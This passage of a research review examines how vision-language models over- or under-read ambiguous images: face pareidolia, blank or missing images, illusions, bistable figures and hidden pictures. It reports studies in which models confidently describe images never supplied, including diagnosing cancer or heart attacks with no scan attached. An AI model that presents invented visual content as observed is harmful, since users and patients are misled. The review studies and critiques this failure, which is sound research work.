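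Chen and colleagues then asked Qwen2-VL the same questions without an image. It again answered "human" when the categories had definitions, even after the team moved "human" from first to last on the list. When asked to describe the missing image, it gave the same description of a person in a room. It also described a person when shown solid white and solid black images. Each result is a single answer, because the team always took the most probable token, but the results suggest that a featureless patch influences this model about as much as no image does. The person it describes seems to come from the language prior.

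### Wording can create or remove selectivity

The team tested three wordings. The bare wording listed only the five category names. The defined wording, used for the table above, explained each name. In the face-explicit wording, the team also told the model that the crop might contain "a face-like pattern" and expanded the human category to include human-like face patterns. The next table gives the selectivity against backgrounds, in percentage points.

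| Model | Bare | Defined | Face-explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | −5.8 | +46.8 | −3.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | +0.2 | −0.2 | −5.5 |
| SmolVLM | +2.5 | +4.5 | +4.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | +8.0 | −9.5 | −6.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | +34.2 | −6.8 | +6.0 |

LLaVA-1.5 was strongly selective only with the defined wording, under which it never called a plain patch human. Changing that wording to mention a possible face and broaden two of the definitions led it to call 96 per cent of the regions human, along with almost all the backgrounds and every scrambled region and plain patch. With bare names, it called 11 per cent of the regions and 17 per cent of the backgrounds human.

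When the category is worded to include human-like face patterns, "human" can mean that something looks like a human face, which may be a reasonable answer for a socket. This could explain some of the increase for the face-like regions, but it can't justify calling a plain patch of colour human.

Qwen2-VL stopped calling plain patches human when given the bare wording, but this may have been because "other" normally came last in the list of categories. With the bare names and no image, the model chose whichever category came last, and it answered "human" when the team moved "human" to the end.

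SmolVLM's answers changed least across the three wordings. With each, it called 4 to 6 per cent of the regions human, and it never called a plain patch human. The percentages for all three wordings come from the same 400 pictures, so a different collection could produce a different pattern.

### What CLIP can choose instead of a face

The smaller version of CLIP labelled 86 per cent of the scrambled regions human under the defined wording, but only 71 per cent of 500 photographs of real people. The edges between the shuffled tiles may not be the only cause. Drawing a grid over the intact regions raised the share labelled human from 19 to 72 per cent, but blurring the regions, which creates no such edges, raised it to 84 per cent.

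The text for "other" is a better explanation. In the defined wording it was "none of the above", which only makes sense when read with the rest of the list. CLIP encodes each text separately, so "the above" refers to nothing and the phrase describes no particular kind of image. A scrambled region or plain patch therefore gets whichever face text it matches best.

When Chen and colleagues used "not a face" instead, the smaller CLIP classified 86 per cent of the plain patches as human. They then used four texts per category, with concrete descriptions of "other" such as "a texture or pattern that is not a face". The share of plain patches classified as human fell to zero for both versions, and most scrambled regions were classified as "other". Selectivity against backgrounds rose to 6.5 points for the smaller CLIP and 16 for the larger one.

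The new set also changed the texts for the face categories, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the "other" category. It didn't fully solve the problem either. The team made another control by keeping a region's mix of coarse and fine patterns but moving them out of alignment, which leaves no recognisable face. The larger CLIP still labelled 58 per cent of these images human, compared with 36 per cent of the intact regions.

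CLIP's text encoder may also be biased towards human faces. In the larger version, the text "a face" has a similarity of 0.915 to "a human face" and 0.869 to "an animal face". An image that looks vaguely like any kind of face may therefore be closest to "a human face".

Wording also affects how well CLIP distinguishes real objects from look-alikes. Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, collected about 500 pictures of real animals, vehicles and houses and 700 of look-alikes, including toys, statues, drawings and chance resemblances. They gave CLIP one text for the real object and another for the look-alike. Accuracy was 81 per cent when the look-alike text was "an image of an object that looks like a [object]", but only 59 per cent when it was "a photo of a [object] pareidolia". Always answering "look-alike" would have been correct about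 58 per cent of the time.

Cohen and colleagues then subtracted the average image vector for real objects from the average for look-alikes, which gave a direction that separates the two groups. They tested each category using a direction calculated from the other categories. With this direction alone, they classified 88 per cent of the pictures correctly, and combining it with text raised this to about 95 per cent. CLIP's image vectors therefore contain information that an ordinary text prompt may fail to use. However, some of that information may be about materials and drawing styles, because many of the look-alikes were toys, statues and drawings.

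CLIP doesn't find something in every ambiguous picture. In *Diamonds in the Sky* (Horovicz, Hel-Or and Moses, 2026), it found no animals in clouds cut out of 50 photographs of the sky. People who looked at some of the same clouds reported at least one animal in 46 per cent of their responses. CLIP can find no animal only if its list of labels includes a non-animal option or the user sets a minimum score. People also disagreed about which animals they saw, so when CLIP doesn't report an animal that someone saw, it isn't necessarily a mistake.

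### The earlier version and newer models

Chen and colleagues drew different conclusions in the first version of *When Visual Evidence is Ambiguous*. They tested LLaVA-1.5, the two versions of CLIP, a ViT and two detectors on the face-like regions, without the matched controls. LLaVA-1.5 classified 73 per cent of the non-human images as human and showed almost no uncertainty. The ViT spread its probability across the categories and rarely chose "human". The researchers concluded that the ViT's uncertainty protected it from bias, and that low uncertainty could accompany either caution or extreme over-interpretation.

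The revision, whose controls make it more reliable on how these models behave, does not support two other conclusions from that version, that LLaVA-1.5 was the most biased model and that wording mainly changed the strength of the bias, not the ranking of the model families. With bare names, LLaVA-1.5 called 11 per cent of the regions human, against 59 per cent for the larger CLIP. With the face-explicit wording, the order reversed, with LLaVA-1.5 at 96 per cent and the larger CLIP at 17. With the defined wording, LLaVA-1.5's "human" answers depended more clearly on the face-like pattern than any other model's did.

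All three generative models in the revision date from before 2026 and are small enough that the team ran them on a laptop. Nobody appears to have published the same test on a current frontier model. The closest evidence is Asadi and colleagues' finding that frontier models readily describe images they were never given, but this doesn't show how those models would answer when given a plain patch or a scrambled face. The complete test would take 4,800 questions per model, with four inputs for each of the 400 pictures and three wordings for each input.

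## Answers about blank, noisy and missing images

The less an image shows, the more a VLM's answer depends on the language prior. Researchers have tested VLMs on photographs with added noise, on pure static, and on questions with no image.

### How the language prior fills the gap

The probability of a token has two parts when written as a logarithm:

log p(token | image, question) = log p(token | question) + image term

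The first part is the language prior. The image term is positive for tokens the image makes more likely and negative for tokens it makes less likely. If the image doesn't change any token's probability, the image term is always zero and the prior determines the answer.

Suppose a user asks, "What colour is the car in this picture?" Without a picture, a model might give "red" a probability of 40 per cent, "white" 25, "black" 20 and "blue" 10, with 5 per cent left for replies such as "I can't see a picture". A clear photograph of a blue car might multiply the odds of "blue" by 500, which raises its probability to 98 per cent. A dark, blurred photograph of the car might only double the odds, which raises "blue" to 18 per cent and leaves "red" the most probable answer at 36. A system that always takes the most probable token will then answer "red", just as it would with no picture. The user reads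 "The car is red" and can't tell that the model gave "red" a probability of only 36 per cent.

The reply that points out the problem starts with only 5 per cent because the question assumes there is a picture with a car in it. Asadi and colleagues suggest that training encourages models to answer such questions from the text, though they have not tested this directly. Training makes the correct answer more probable however the model arrives at it, so it does little to teach the model to use the image when the answer can be worked out from the question.

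A language model can also learn a lot about what things look like without any images. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models on different kinds of text before connecting them to an image encoder. Models later did better on tests that depend heavily on vision if they had been trained on reasoning text, such as code and mathematics, or on text rich in visual description, such as writing about art and food. A small amount of visual description was crucial, but adding more soon stopped helping. A model can use the knowledge that helps it interpret a real X-ray to write a plausible report when no X-ray is provided.

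Priors can mislead a model even when it has a good image. Park, Kim and Kim (2025), in *HalLoc*, define a language-prior hallucination as a false answer that is more probable than the true one given the question alone. To look for such errors, they asked VLMs yes-or-no questions about combinations that often occur together, with "yes" correct for half of them. When the questions concerned the scene, such as the weather or the type of place, the models answered "yes" 81 per cent of the time and were correct only 35 per cent of the time. These figures imply that they said "yes" to about two-thirds of the questions where "yes" was right and about 95 per cent of those where it was wrong. The models did not have a general habit of agreeing, because they answered "yes" to only 32 per cent of questions about attributes such as colour. But the results were almost the same when Park and colleagues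 chose the scene questions to match associations with the image instead of the text, so the results don't show which kind of association was responsible.

### Photographs with added noise

In *EAZY*, Che, Liu and colleagues (2025) began with 200 photographs in which LLaVA-1.5 reliably described a total of 284 objects that weren't there. They gradually added noise until the photographs were indistinguishable from static. The number of false objects fell, which they attribute mainly to shorter descriptions. But after 100 steps of noise, the vast majority of the false objects were ones the model had not reported for the clean photograph. The count can therefore fall even as the descriptions have less and less to do with the picture.

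Che and colleagues used the noise to estimate what causes false objects. After 300 steps, when little of the photograph remained, 20 per cent of the false objects were ones the model had also reported for the clean version. The model still reported 43 per cent of these in another test, in which the researchers replaced with zeros the few image vectors that received the most attention when it named each object. They attribute the objects that remained in both tests, 8.6 per cent of the total, mainly to the language prior. They attribute 80 per cent to "visual bias", meaning that something in the image misled the model, and the remaining 11.4 per cent to other causes.

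The estimate for the language prior is probably too low. Suppose a model recognises a kitchen and adds a refrigerator that isn't there, because descriptions of kitchens usually mention one. Noise that hides the kitchen will also remove the refrigerator from the model's answer, so the method would count it as visual bias, even though it came from an association the model could have learned from text alone. The method also doesn't explain the new objects. Because noise has almost erased the photograph, they probably come mostly from the language prior, the encoder's response to noise, or both.

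In some cases, though, the photograph clearly contributed. When LLaVA-1.5 reported a television that wasn't there, its attention was mostly on a microwave with a similar glass front. When it reported a laptop that wasn't there, its attention was on a black notebook. Setting the eight most-attended of the 576 image vectors to zero removed about 80 per cent of false objects but only 10 per cent of real ones. Errors like these resemble pareidolia, since something in the image looks a little like the reported object.

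Park and colleagues also report a "gradual increase" in hallucination as noise grows, but they measured it with a detector they had trained to estimate how likely each word of a description is to be false. They added noise that partly obscured correctly described objects in the images, then ran the detector again. Its average estimate rose only slightly, from 19.7 per cent to 20.0 with weaker noise and 20.8 with stronger noise. The descriptions stayed the same, so the test doesn't show that noise makes VLMs write more false ones.

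### Pure static

In *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models*, Seth, Manocha and Agarwal (2024) gave two VLMs images of pure Gaussian noise, which looks like static, and asked about objects such as clocks and cars. A correct reply had to say the object was not there, and the researchers called the share of correct replies "No accuracy".

| Kind of question | Example | LLaVA-1.5 | mPLUG-OWL2 |
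|---|---|---|---|
| Location | "Where is the clock in the image?" | 69% | 72% |
| Surroundings | "Identify surrounding objects near the car in the image" | 15% | 16% |
| Hypothetical change | "What if we removed the car from the image?" | 10% | 12% |

The images were equally uninformative for all three kinds of question, so the large differences must come from the wording and the scoring. The main scoring method searched each reply for words such as "no", "not" and "none". "The image would still be static" is a correct reply to the last example but contains none of these words, so the lowest figures may be somewhat too low. The test shows that a model can correctly say an object is absent when asked one question and treat it as present when asked another, but both models are now old and the test is mainly of historical interest.

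Seth and colleagues suggest that the models hallucinate because they give too little attention to the image. When LLaVA-1.5 answered questions about photographs, its average attention to the image vectors was close to zero. But there are 576 of these vectors, one for each patch, so the average would be below 0.1 per cent even if half of the model's attention went to the image. The measurement therefore can't show that the model ignored the image.

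### Questions with no image

A blank picture can have much the same effect as a missing one. Qwen2-VL, for example, gave the same description of a person for a plain patch and for no image. Asadi and colleagues tested much larger models for mirages. They counted a description as a mirage only if it contained no expression of doubt and no acknowledgement that it was based on an assumption. "The lungs are clear" would count, but "A typical chest X-ray would show clear lungs" would not.

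Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories, including medical scans, birds, licence plates, paintings and circuit diagrams. Each question asks about an image, but the researchers attached none. For example, they asked a model to name the type of fracture visible in an X-ray. They added no other instructions, except that questions with a possible non-visual meaning, such as one about the phase of the moon, ended with "Answer based on the image." GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty:

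mirage rate = 100% − share of replies that did either

The average rate was over 60 per cent for the models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The formula may overstate the rate slightly, because it would also count a reply that refused to answer for some other reason. GPT-5 also judged its own replies as well as the other models'. All of these models date from 2025, and later ones may perform differently.

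The published examples leave little doubt that the behaviour is real. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, each with appropriate anatomical details. When asked about an object in the sky, one model described Saturn's rings, another the ice cap of Mars and a third the craters of the Moon. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a crowd. It also identified the language of a newspaper as Spanish in one setting and Chinese in another. All these answers are plausible given the questions, but their variety suggests that the models were not recalling a particular image that belonged to each question.

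The researchers told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, which was meant to improve accuracy but made the problem worse. Most models then produced mirages 90 to 100 per cent of the time. The instruction implies that there is visual evidence, which may make the models even less likely to say that the image is missing.

The rates above apply to models used through a programming interface. In the companies' chat apps, the same models more often reported that an image was missing, and Asadi and colleagues infer that the apps have additional safeguards. But adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question raised the apps' mirage rates to levels similar to those above. Because this line falsely indicates that an image is attached, it is a harder test than just omitting the image. A similar mismatch could occur in practice if a program records an upload but fails to pass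 on the file.

### Diagnoses without a scan

Asadi and colleagues used the same line to study medical mirages. They told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached, then asked it to describe the image and give a final diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of image: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram (ECG), a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. Only the random seed changed between repetitions, so the spread of answers approximates the model's language prior for that request.

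The most common answers included "normal" and replies with no diagnosis, including those that mentioned the missing image. But diagnoses of disease together were considerably more common than "normal". Frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack called STEMI, all of which would call for urgent action. A patient whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could receive a diagnosis of skin cancer.

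Whether this counts as a bias towards disease depends on how often real images of each type show disease. Many real pathology slides do, because doctors often order them when they already suspect cancer, whereas most moles that people photograph are harmless. The study didn't compare the model's answers with the frequency of each diagnosis among real patients. The request for a "final diagnosis" may also have encouraged the model to name a disease, and the researchers tested only one model this way. The answers are unacceptable either way, because even a diagnosis that matched the real frequencies would not be based on any information about the particular patient.

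Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 answered multiple-choice questions less accurately when they told it that the image had been removed and asked it to guess than when the image was left out without comment. They suggest that the model has two modes, and that acting as though an image exists lets it draw on associations it doesn't use when guessing. But the request to guess also asked for reasons and came after an instruction to answer from the image. These changes might have affected accuracy on their own.

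### Looking for mirages inside the model

A model may also ignore an image it was given. This is harder to detect, because a description that fits the image could come from the image or from a lucky guess based on the model's prior. Ben-Levi and colleagues looked in the models' internal activity for signs of which it was.

The researchers first labelled the model's answers. GPT-4o-mini reworded each question four times without changing its meaning, and the model under study answered every version with and without the image. They labelled the answer given with the image "mirage-like" if the two answers agreed and used similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the answer given without the image expressed uncertainty or stated that the image was needed. They set aside the other cases. When different wordings of one question produced both labels, they paired one answer of each kind, so that both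 answers in a pair had the same image and almost the same question.

They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that use the numbers inside a network. The simplest takes a vector h from one layer of the language model and calculates

p(mirage-like) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. A second kind of probe uses the difference between the vectors the model produces with and without the image. For comparison, the researchers trained a classifier on nothing but the words of the answers. The table shows the accuracy of each method after training on the matched pairs. Guessing would be right half the time. VQA-RAD contains short questions about medical scans, MMMU-Pro has university-level questions from many subjects, and MedXpertQA has difficult medical cases.

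| Model and method | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, simple probe | 75% | 65% | 68% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, difference probe | 97% | 91% | 71% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, words only | 62% | 58% | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, simple probe | 72% | 58% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, difference probe | 96% | 79% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, words only | 59% | 55% | 45% |

The difference probe's impressive results came from a partly circular task. The researchers had labelled an answer mirage-like because it resembled the answer given without the image. Similar answers tend to produce similar vectors inside the model, so a small difference nearly reveals the label. The simple probe is a fairer test because it doesn't use the answer without the image. It did clearly better than the words alone on VQA-RAD, but its lead was often small elsewhere. For Ovis on MedXpertQA, the lead was about one percentage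 point, with only 18 examples in the set of pairs.

Ben-Levi and colleagues found no detectable signal in the image encoder or the projector. For the matched pairs, this result was inevitable, so it does not show that mirages arise in the language model. In a standard VLM, the encoder and projector process the image without the question. Both answers in a pair came from the same image, so their vectors were identical at this stage and no probe could have told them apart. The larger dataset, which included unpaired answers, was a better test of the encoder. Even there, a signal would mainly have shown that mirage-like answers are more common for some images than for others.

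### One kind of mirage or two?

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In a textual bias, the model answers from the question and ignores visual information. In a spurious image, the model forms an internal representation of visual content that isn't there and answers from that. They suggest that spurious images occur when the question doesn't contain enough information to settle the answer but does evoke a typical picture.

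Their argument starts from the higher accuracy of the probes on VQA-RAD. If its mirages were mostly spurious images, and the other tests had a mixture of both kinds, a single probe should work best on VQA-RAD. GPT-5-mini judged that 98 per cent of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like answers required the image, compared with 58 per cent for MMMU-Pro and 50 per cent for MedXpertQA. The researchers also measured how much the text of a question helps the model, using what they call the Prior Harnessing Index:

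PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

Ovis's average PHI was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. With natural logarithms, this means the question typically made the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable on MMMU-Pro but reduced its probability by about a third on VQA-RAD. Within VQA-RAD, mirage-like answers were more common for questions with lower PHI (a correlation of −0.36).

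However, a low PHI doesn't imply that the model represents a false image, because the index is based only on the correct answer. Suppose a model tends to answer "no" when asked whether a scan shows pneumonia, and the correct answer is "yes". The question makes the correct answer less probable, so the PHI is low. The model will also say "no" with or without the scan, so its answer is labelled "mirage-like". But textual bias alone could produce this result, without any false image.

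A more direct test also failed to support the split. If the two kinds of mirage had different internal signatures, probes trained separately on questions that do and don't require the image should have worked better, but their accuracy was only 58 to 61 per cent. Ben-Levi and colleagues respond that the questions people can answer without an image may differ from the ones a model can answer without it.

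The labels are also only a rough guide to whether a model used the image. A model might use a photograph of a banana to answer "yellow", then give the same answer without the photograph, and the method would label the first answer mirage-like. A model that reports that an image is missing might still ignore the image when it gets one. The simple probe therefore suggests that the language model's internal state carries some information about whether an answer would stay the same without the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their two kinds of mirage as a hypothesis, and settling it would require changing the internal representations to see whether the answers change as predicted.

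### Illusory patterns in text

Language models also find unsupported patterns in tasks without images. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) adapted three tasks from Whitson and Galinsky's study. They gave each task to 100 people and collected 100 answers from each of nine language models, including GPT-5.2.

In the first task, participants read 39 statements about animals from two communities, then chose which community a teammate should come from. The statements described 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones from the larger community, and 9 and 4 from the smaller, so the proportions were identical. The second task had the same design, but used good and bad news about two companies, with 24 statements about one and 12 about the other. In the third, participants read two stories with suggestive coincidences. In one, a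 worker notices a jump in emails between the boss and a colleague and is then refused a promotion. Participants rated how likely the events were to be connected, from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain".

| Result | People | Average of nine models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the smaller community | 46% | 15% | 12% |
| Chose the smaller company | 40% | 31% | 43% |
| Average rating of a connection | 4.3 | 5.4 | 6.2 |

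Mai and colleagues conclude that most of the models show a stronger bias toward illusory patterns than people do. But the preference for the larger community could have another explanation. Someone who starts out neutral might count one extra good deed and one extra bad deed for each community. The larger community then has 19 good deeds out of 28 (67.9 per cent), and the smaller has 10 out of 15 (66.7 per cent). A slight preference for the larger one is reasonable, because there is more evidence that it is mostly good. A model that applied this slight preference consistently could choose the larger community almost every time, while the choices of 100 different people would vary more.

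This explanation doesn't cover all the results. In another test with four of the models, the researchers gave the smaller group a slightly better record, with 9 good deeds and 4 bad ones, compared with 16 and 8 for the larger group. The models still chose the smaller group only 22 to 35 per cent of the time. When both groups had the same number of statements, the models mostly preferred the one with the better record, so they could use proportions in that case.

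Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the effect in the community and coincidence tasks, but on average they still showed it more strongly than people did. Mai and colleagues also shifted the internal activity of three small models towards the state produced by a reminder to consider uncertainty and other explanations. This lowered one Llama model's average rating of the coincidences from 5.9 to 4.5.

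The coincidence stories provide the clearest evidence of overinterpretation. Mai and colleagues wrote versions in which the order of events counted against a connection, such as one where the boss decided on the promotion before the emails increased. The four models they tested rated these about 2.6 on average. When the stories included direct evidence of a connection, the ratings rose to between 6.6 and 7.0. The models therefore responded to the strength of the evidence, but three of the four rated the original stories between 5.9 and 6.2, much closer to their ratings for the stories with direct evidence than to "uncertain".

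## How the question and prior knowledge settle an ambiguous image

Unlike static, the duck-rabbit drawing contains good evidence for two objects. Psychologists call such figures bistable, because people can see either object but usually only one at a time. The question and the model's existing knowledge can determine which one the model reports.

### Figures with two readings

In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, an early study, Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024) tested twelve VLMs on 29 bistable images. They gave each model two candidate descriptions of each image and calculated which one the model gave a higher probability. They also altered each image in 116 ways by changing its brightness, tint or rotation.

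Most models clearly preferred one reading of an ambiguous image. Changing the brightness or tint barely affected this preference, even when the change left only a single colour. At that point the preference can only have come from the text. Some versions of BLIP-2, trained on the same images but using different language models, had almost opposite preferences for some figures.

The researchers concluded that changing the text affected the models more than changing the image, but their detailed results are mixed. Swapping in synonyms usually had a mild effect. The choice among the seven prompts they compared made little difference on average, though it mattered a lot for some models. Rotating the image changed the answers much more than altering its colour did. The conclusion therefore holds best for changes in brightness and tint, which mostly leave the shapes in a figure intact.

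Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, found that both the image and the text affect how models interpret an ambiguous picture. They tested five LLaVA models and four others on the duck-rabbit, and generated 50 similar images that the models were unlikely to have seen before. Turning the original drawing slightly changed the preferred answer from duck to rabbit. A red circle near the rabbit's mouth or the duck's beak made the models more likely to name that animal.

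Adding "It's Easter" or "It starts with 'r'" to the question also made "rabbit" a more likely answer. But when the picture clearly showed only a duck, the same hints almost never led to the answer "rabbit". Bayes' rule would predict this, since a change in expectations matters most when the evidence is balanced.

The models rarely mentioned both animals, even when asked to list every animal in the image. At the angles where the two readings were equally likely, LLaVA-1.5 gave only about 10 per cent of the probability to answers naming more than one animal. For pictures of a duck and a rabbit side by side, it gave such answers at least 98 per cent. The LLaVA models also counted one object in the ambiguous drawing, which is reasonable.

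A question can also make a model choose between readings when it otherwise would not. In *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, Agate (2026) had LLaVA-1.6 describe each of 83 ambiguous images 40 times. For ten images, at least 95 per cent of the descriptions gave neither reading. The model called a Necker cube, which people can see as viewed from above or below, "a wireframe drawing of a cube". When Agate asked "Is this an X or a Y?" instead, the model chose a reading for all ten. It split its answers about evenly for the three Necker cubes and gave the same reading at least 70 per cent of the time for each of the other seven.

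"A wireframe drawing of a cube" is a correct description, though Agate treats neutral descriptions like it as a refusal to commit. The forced question made the answers worse because it did not allow "either" as a reply.

Agate also looked for features in the image encoder that respond to each reading, and reports that both sets were active for 50 of 69 images. The test was lenient because it counted the rabbit features as active if they exceeded their median level on pictures of ducks, which half of ordinary duck pictures would do by definition. The duck-rabbit result, with both sets active for all 12 drawings, is still hard to explain by chance. For drawings that show either a vase or two faces, both sets were active for only 7 of 16.

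### Illusions that are no longer there

Models may also recognise a famous figure and repeat what people usually say about it. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, tested this by altering ten well-known illusions to remove the illusion. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines appear to differ in length. Ullman drew a version in which one line really was much longer. Another altered picture showed an ordinary duck.

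The three leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and a Gemini model, treated most of the altered pictures as illusions. When the question began "In the following visual illusion", they treated all or nearly all of them that way. They also reported illusions in some of the simple control images. The study used only one altered picture per illusion, which is too few to estimate precise rates, but it shows that a familiar layout can lead a model to give the usual answer when that answer is wrong.

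Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, used far more pictures, based on 27 illusions. They asked each model whether the two parts being compared were the same and, separately, whether they were different. They gave credit only when the model answered both questions correctly. The table shows the results for GPT-5.

| Picture | Original version | Version with a real difference |
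|---|---|---|
| Full illusion | 92% | 4% |
| Illusion-causing elements removed | 97% | 52% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's memory of the illusions overrides what is in the picture. The first row fits this explanation, but memory is only part of the problem, because in the second row GPT-5 missed about half of the real differences even when nothing around them suggested an illusion. A model that always answered "the same" would score 100 per cent on the original versions and zero on the others, so some of the errors may come from a general tendency to give that answer. The researchers also found different patterns in other models, including some small Qwen models that seemed to have trouble with the visual comparison itself.

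*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested the more recent Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. The wording of the question made a very large difference to the models' answers. The table shows how often they gave the answer the illusion suggests.

| Model | "Which line is actually longer?" | "The two lines are the same length. Even so, which line looks longer?" |
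|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 13% | 71% |
| Haiku 5.5 with thinking | 3% | 81% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.4% | 89% |
| Sonnet 5.5 with thinking | 0.6% | 87% |

The answers in the last column may not be mistakes. The top line can look longer to people and still be the same length, just as a socket can look like a face without being one. These models mostly distinguished how something looks from how it actually is when the question made clear which one it was about.

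The phrase "even so" invites the model to pick a line, so Watanabe also drew each illusion in reverse. If a model were only biased towards answering "top", it would choose the illusion's side half the time across the two versions. When it named a side, Sonnet with thinking chose the illusion's side 85 per cent of the time, so it was responding to the drawing. But the study can't show whether the model processes the lines as people do or has learned how people describe such drawings.

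Recognition alone seems to explain the models' answers for some figures. In the Kanizsa triangle, three discs with wedges cut out create the impression of a triangle that isn't drawn. Watanabe turned the wedges outwards, which removes this impression for people, but the models still reported a triangle 90 to 100 per cent of the time. This answer is partly defensible, because the three discs do mark the corners of a triangle. The models also reported movement in two patterns that had been altered so that they no longer seem to move.

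These newer models could detect a real difference of 10 per cent in simple drawings. Haiku without thinking was correct 77 per cent of the time, and the other three settings were correct at least 99 per cent of the time. But Watanabe tested this only after removing the elements that cause the illusion, so it is unclear whether the models would notice a real difference in a famous figure, where GPT-5 did worst.

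### Pictures hidden in other pictures

Models can also miss patterns that people see easily. In *Illusory VQA*, Rostamkhani, Ansari and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to hide digits, clothes and animals in other scenes. For example, the hills and trees in a landscape might form a rabbit when seen from a distance. The models had to name the hidden item or say there was none.

| Hidden item | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o after filtering |
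|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 97% | 37% | 68% |
| Animal | 93% | 35% | 84% |
| Item of clothing | 75% | 17% | 49% |

The filter blurred each picture and removed its colour, which hid small details and left the large shapes. *SemVink* (2025) reports an even larger effect from shrinking the image. Models found at most 5 per cent of hidden words and objects at full size, and hints or instructions to zoom out didn't help. Shrinking the images to between 32 and 128 pixels raised accuracy to 91 to 100 per cent. The hidden content was therefore in the original image, but the models did not use it. One likely reason is that a large, faint shape is spread across many patches, each of which looks like an ordinary piece of the landscape.

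Ullman's altered illusions caused models to report things that weren't there (over-reading), while hidden pictures cause them to miss things that most people can see (under-reading). The same model can make both errors. GPT-4o reported illusions in ordinary drawings and missed most of the hidden digits.

Making a model more willing to report patterns would help it find hidden animals but would probably also increase its false alarms. Blurring may have the same drawback, since it made the smaller CLIP model label far more face-like objects as human in the study by Chen and colleagues. A fair test of any such filter should include enough pictures with nothing hidden in them and report the results for those pictures separately.

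### The image against what the model expects

Sometimes the image is clear but contradicts the answer the model would give without it. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, give the example of a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder, which a model may call a parrot because pirates are usually shown with parrots. They tested eleven open models on several hundred such pictures, and included a picture only if the model gave the usual answer, such as "parrot", without the image. With the undamaged picture, the models preferred the answer that matched the image 64 to 82 per cent of the time.

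The researchers then blurred the pictures or added noise, and fitted this formula:

log-odds that the image wins = a × log(clarity) − b × (strength of the expectation) + c

Clarity is 1 for the original picture and falls towards 0 as the damage increases. The strength of the expectation is how much the model prefers the expected answer when it is given no image. The weights a and b show how much each factor matters, and c is a constant.

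For LLaVA-1.5, a is 0.31, so reducing the clarity to a tenth multiplies the odds by 0.1 to the power of 0.31, or about 0.49. If the model's answer would otherwise follow the image 70 per cent of the time, it now does so about 53 per cent of the time. Both weights were reliably positive for ten of the eleven models. The two factors acted independently, so blurring reduced the influence of the image whether the expectation was weak or strong.

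However, these factors explained only 3 to 10 per cent of the variation in the results. They describe an average tendency and do not reliably predict whether a model will misread a particular photograph.

The part of the picture that contradicts the expectation matters most. Blurring only the eagle shifted most models towards "parrot", while removing the colour from an equally large area elsewhere had almost no effect. When the whole picture was badly blurred, restoring only the unexpected object raised the image's win rate by 10 to 35 percentage points. Sharpening the object in a clear picture did not help, although the researchers had predicted it would.

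They ran a shorter version of the test on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Clarity mattered for these models too. The models gave the answer that matched the image 83 to 91 per cent of the time when they saw only the part containing the unexpected object, but 30 to 51 per cent of the time when they saw a random part of the same size. The random part often didn't include the object, so the models had little besides their expectations to go on.

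### Questions that assume an answer

The question "What colour is the woman's hat?" assumes that the picture shows a woman wearing a hat. If it shows only a coat stand, no colour is correct, and the model has to reject the question. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) pairs a picture of a folded newspaper with a question about a magazine. The model searched for something that could be the magazine, chose the newspaper and described its position. When a model was asked about a missing licence plate, its reasoning mentioned the problem, but its answer still gave the position of something else.

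For *VisionTrap*, Saadat, Aziz and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,500 questions about 300 pictures of impossible objects, animals fused with machines, and fictional characters. One question was what a mechanical horse consumes to keep its machinery working. The researchers considered all the questions unanswerable and told the models to abstain by returning the number 5 if a question was unanswerable. The table gives the range of abstention rates across the three kinds of picture.

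| Model | With four suggested answers | Without suggested answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48–74% | 69–93% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14–34% | 50–81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15–29% | 47–70% |
| LLaVA 7B | 0–4% | 95–98% |

Saadat and colleagues conclude that suggested answers discourage models from abstaining. This is plausible, but the comparison is flawed because both prompts included the instruction to "just write the option number", and without suggested answers the only number available was 5. A model that followed the instruction literally would therefore always appear to abstain. LLaVA probably did something like this, because it also returned 5 for 97 per cent of 1,000 ordinary questions that had answers. Some of the "unanswerable" questions are also debatable. For example, a model could reasonably use the myth to answer a question about how Zeus generates electricity.

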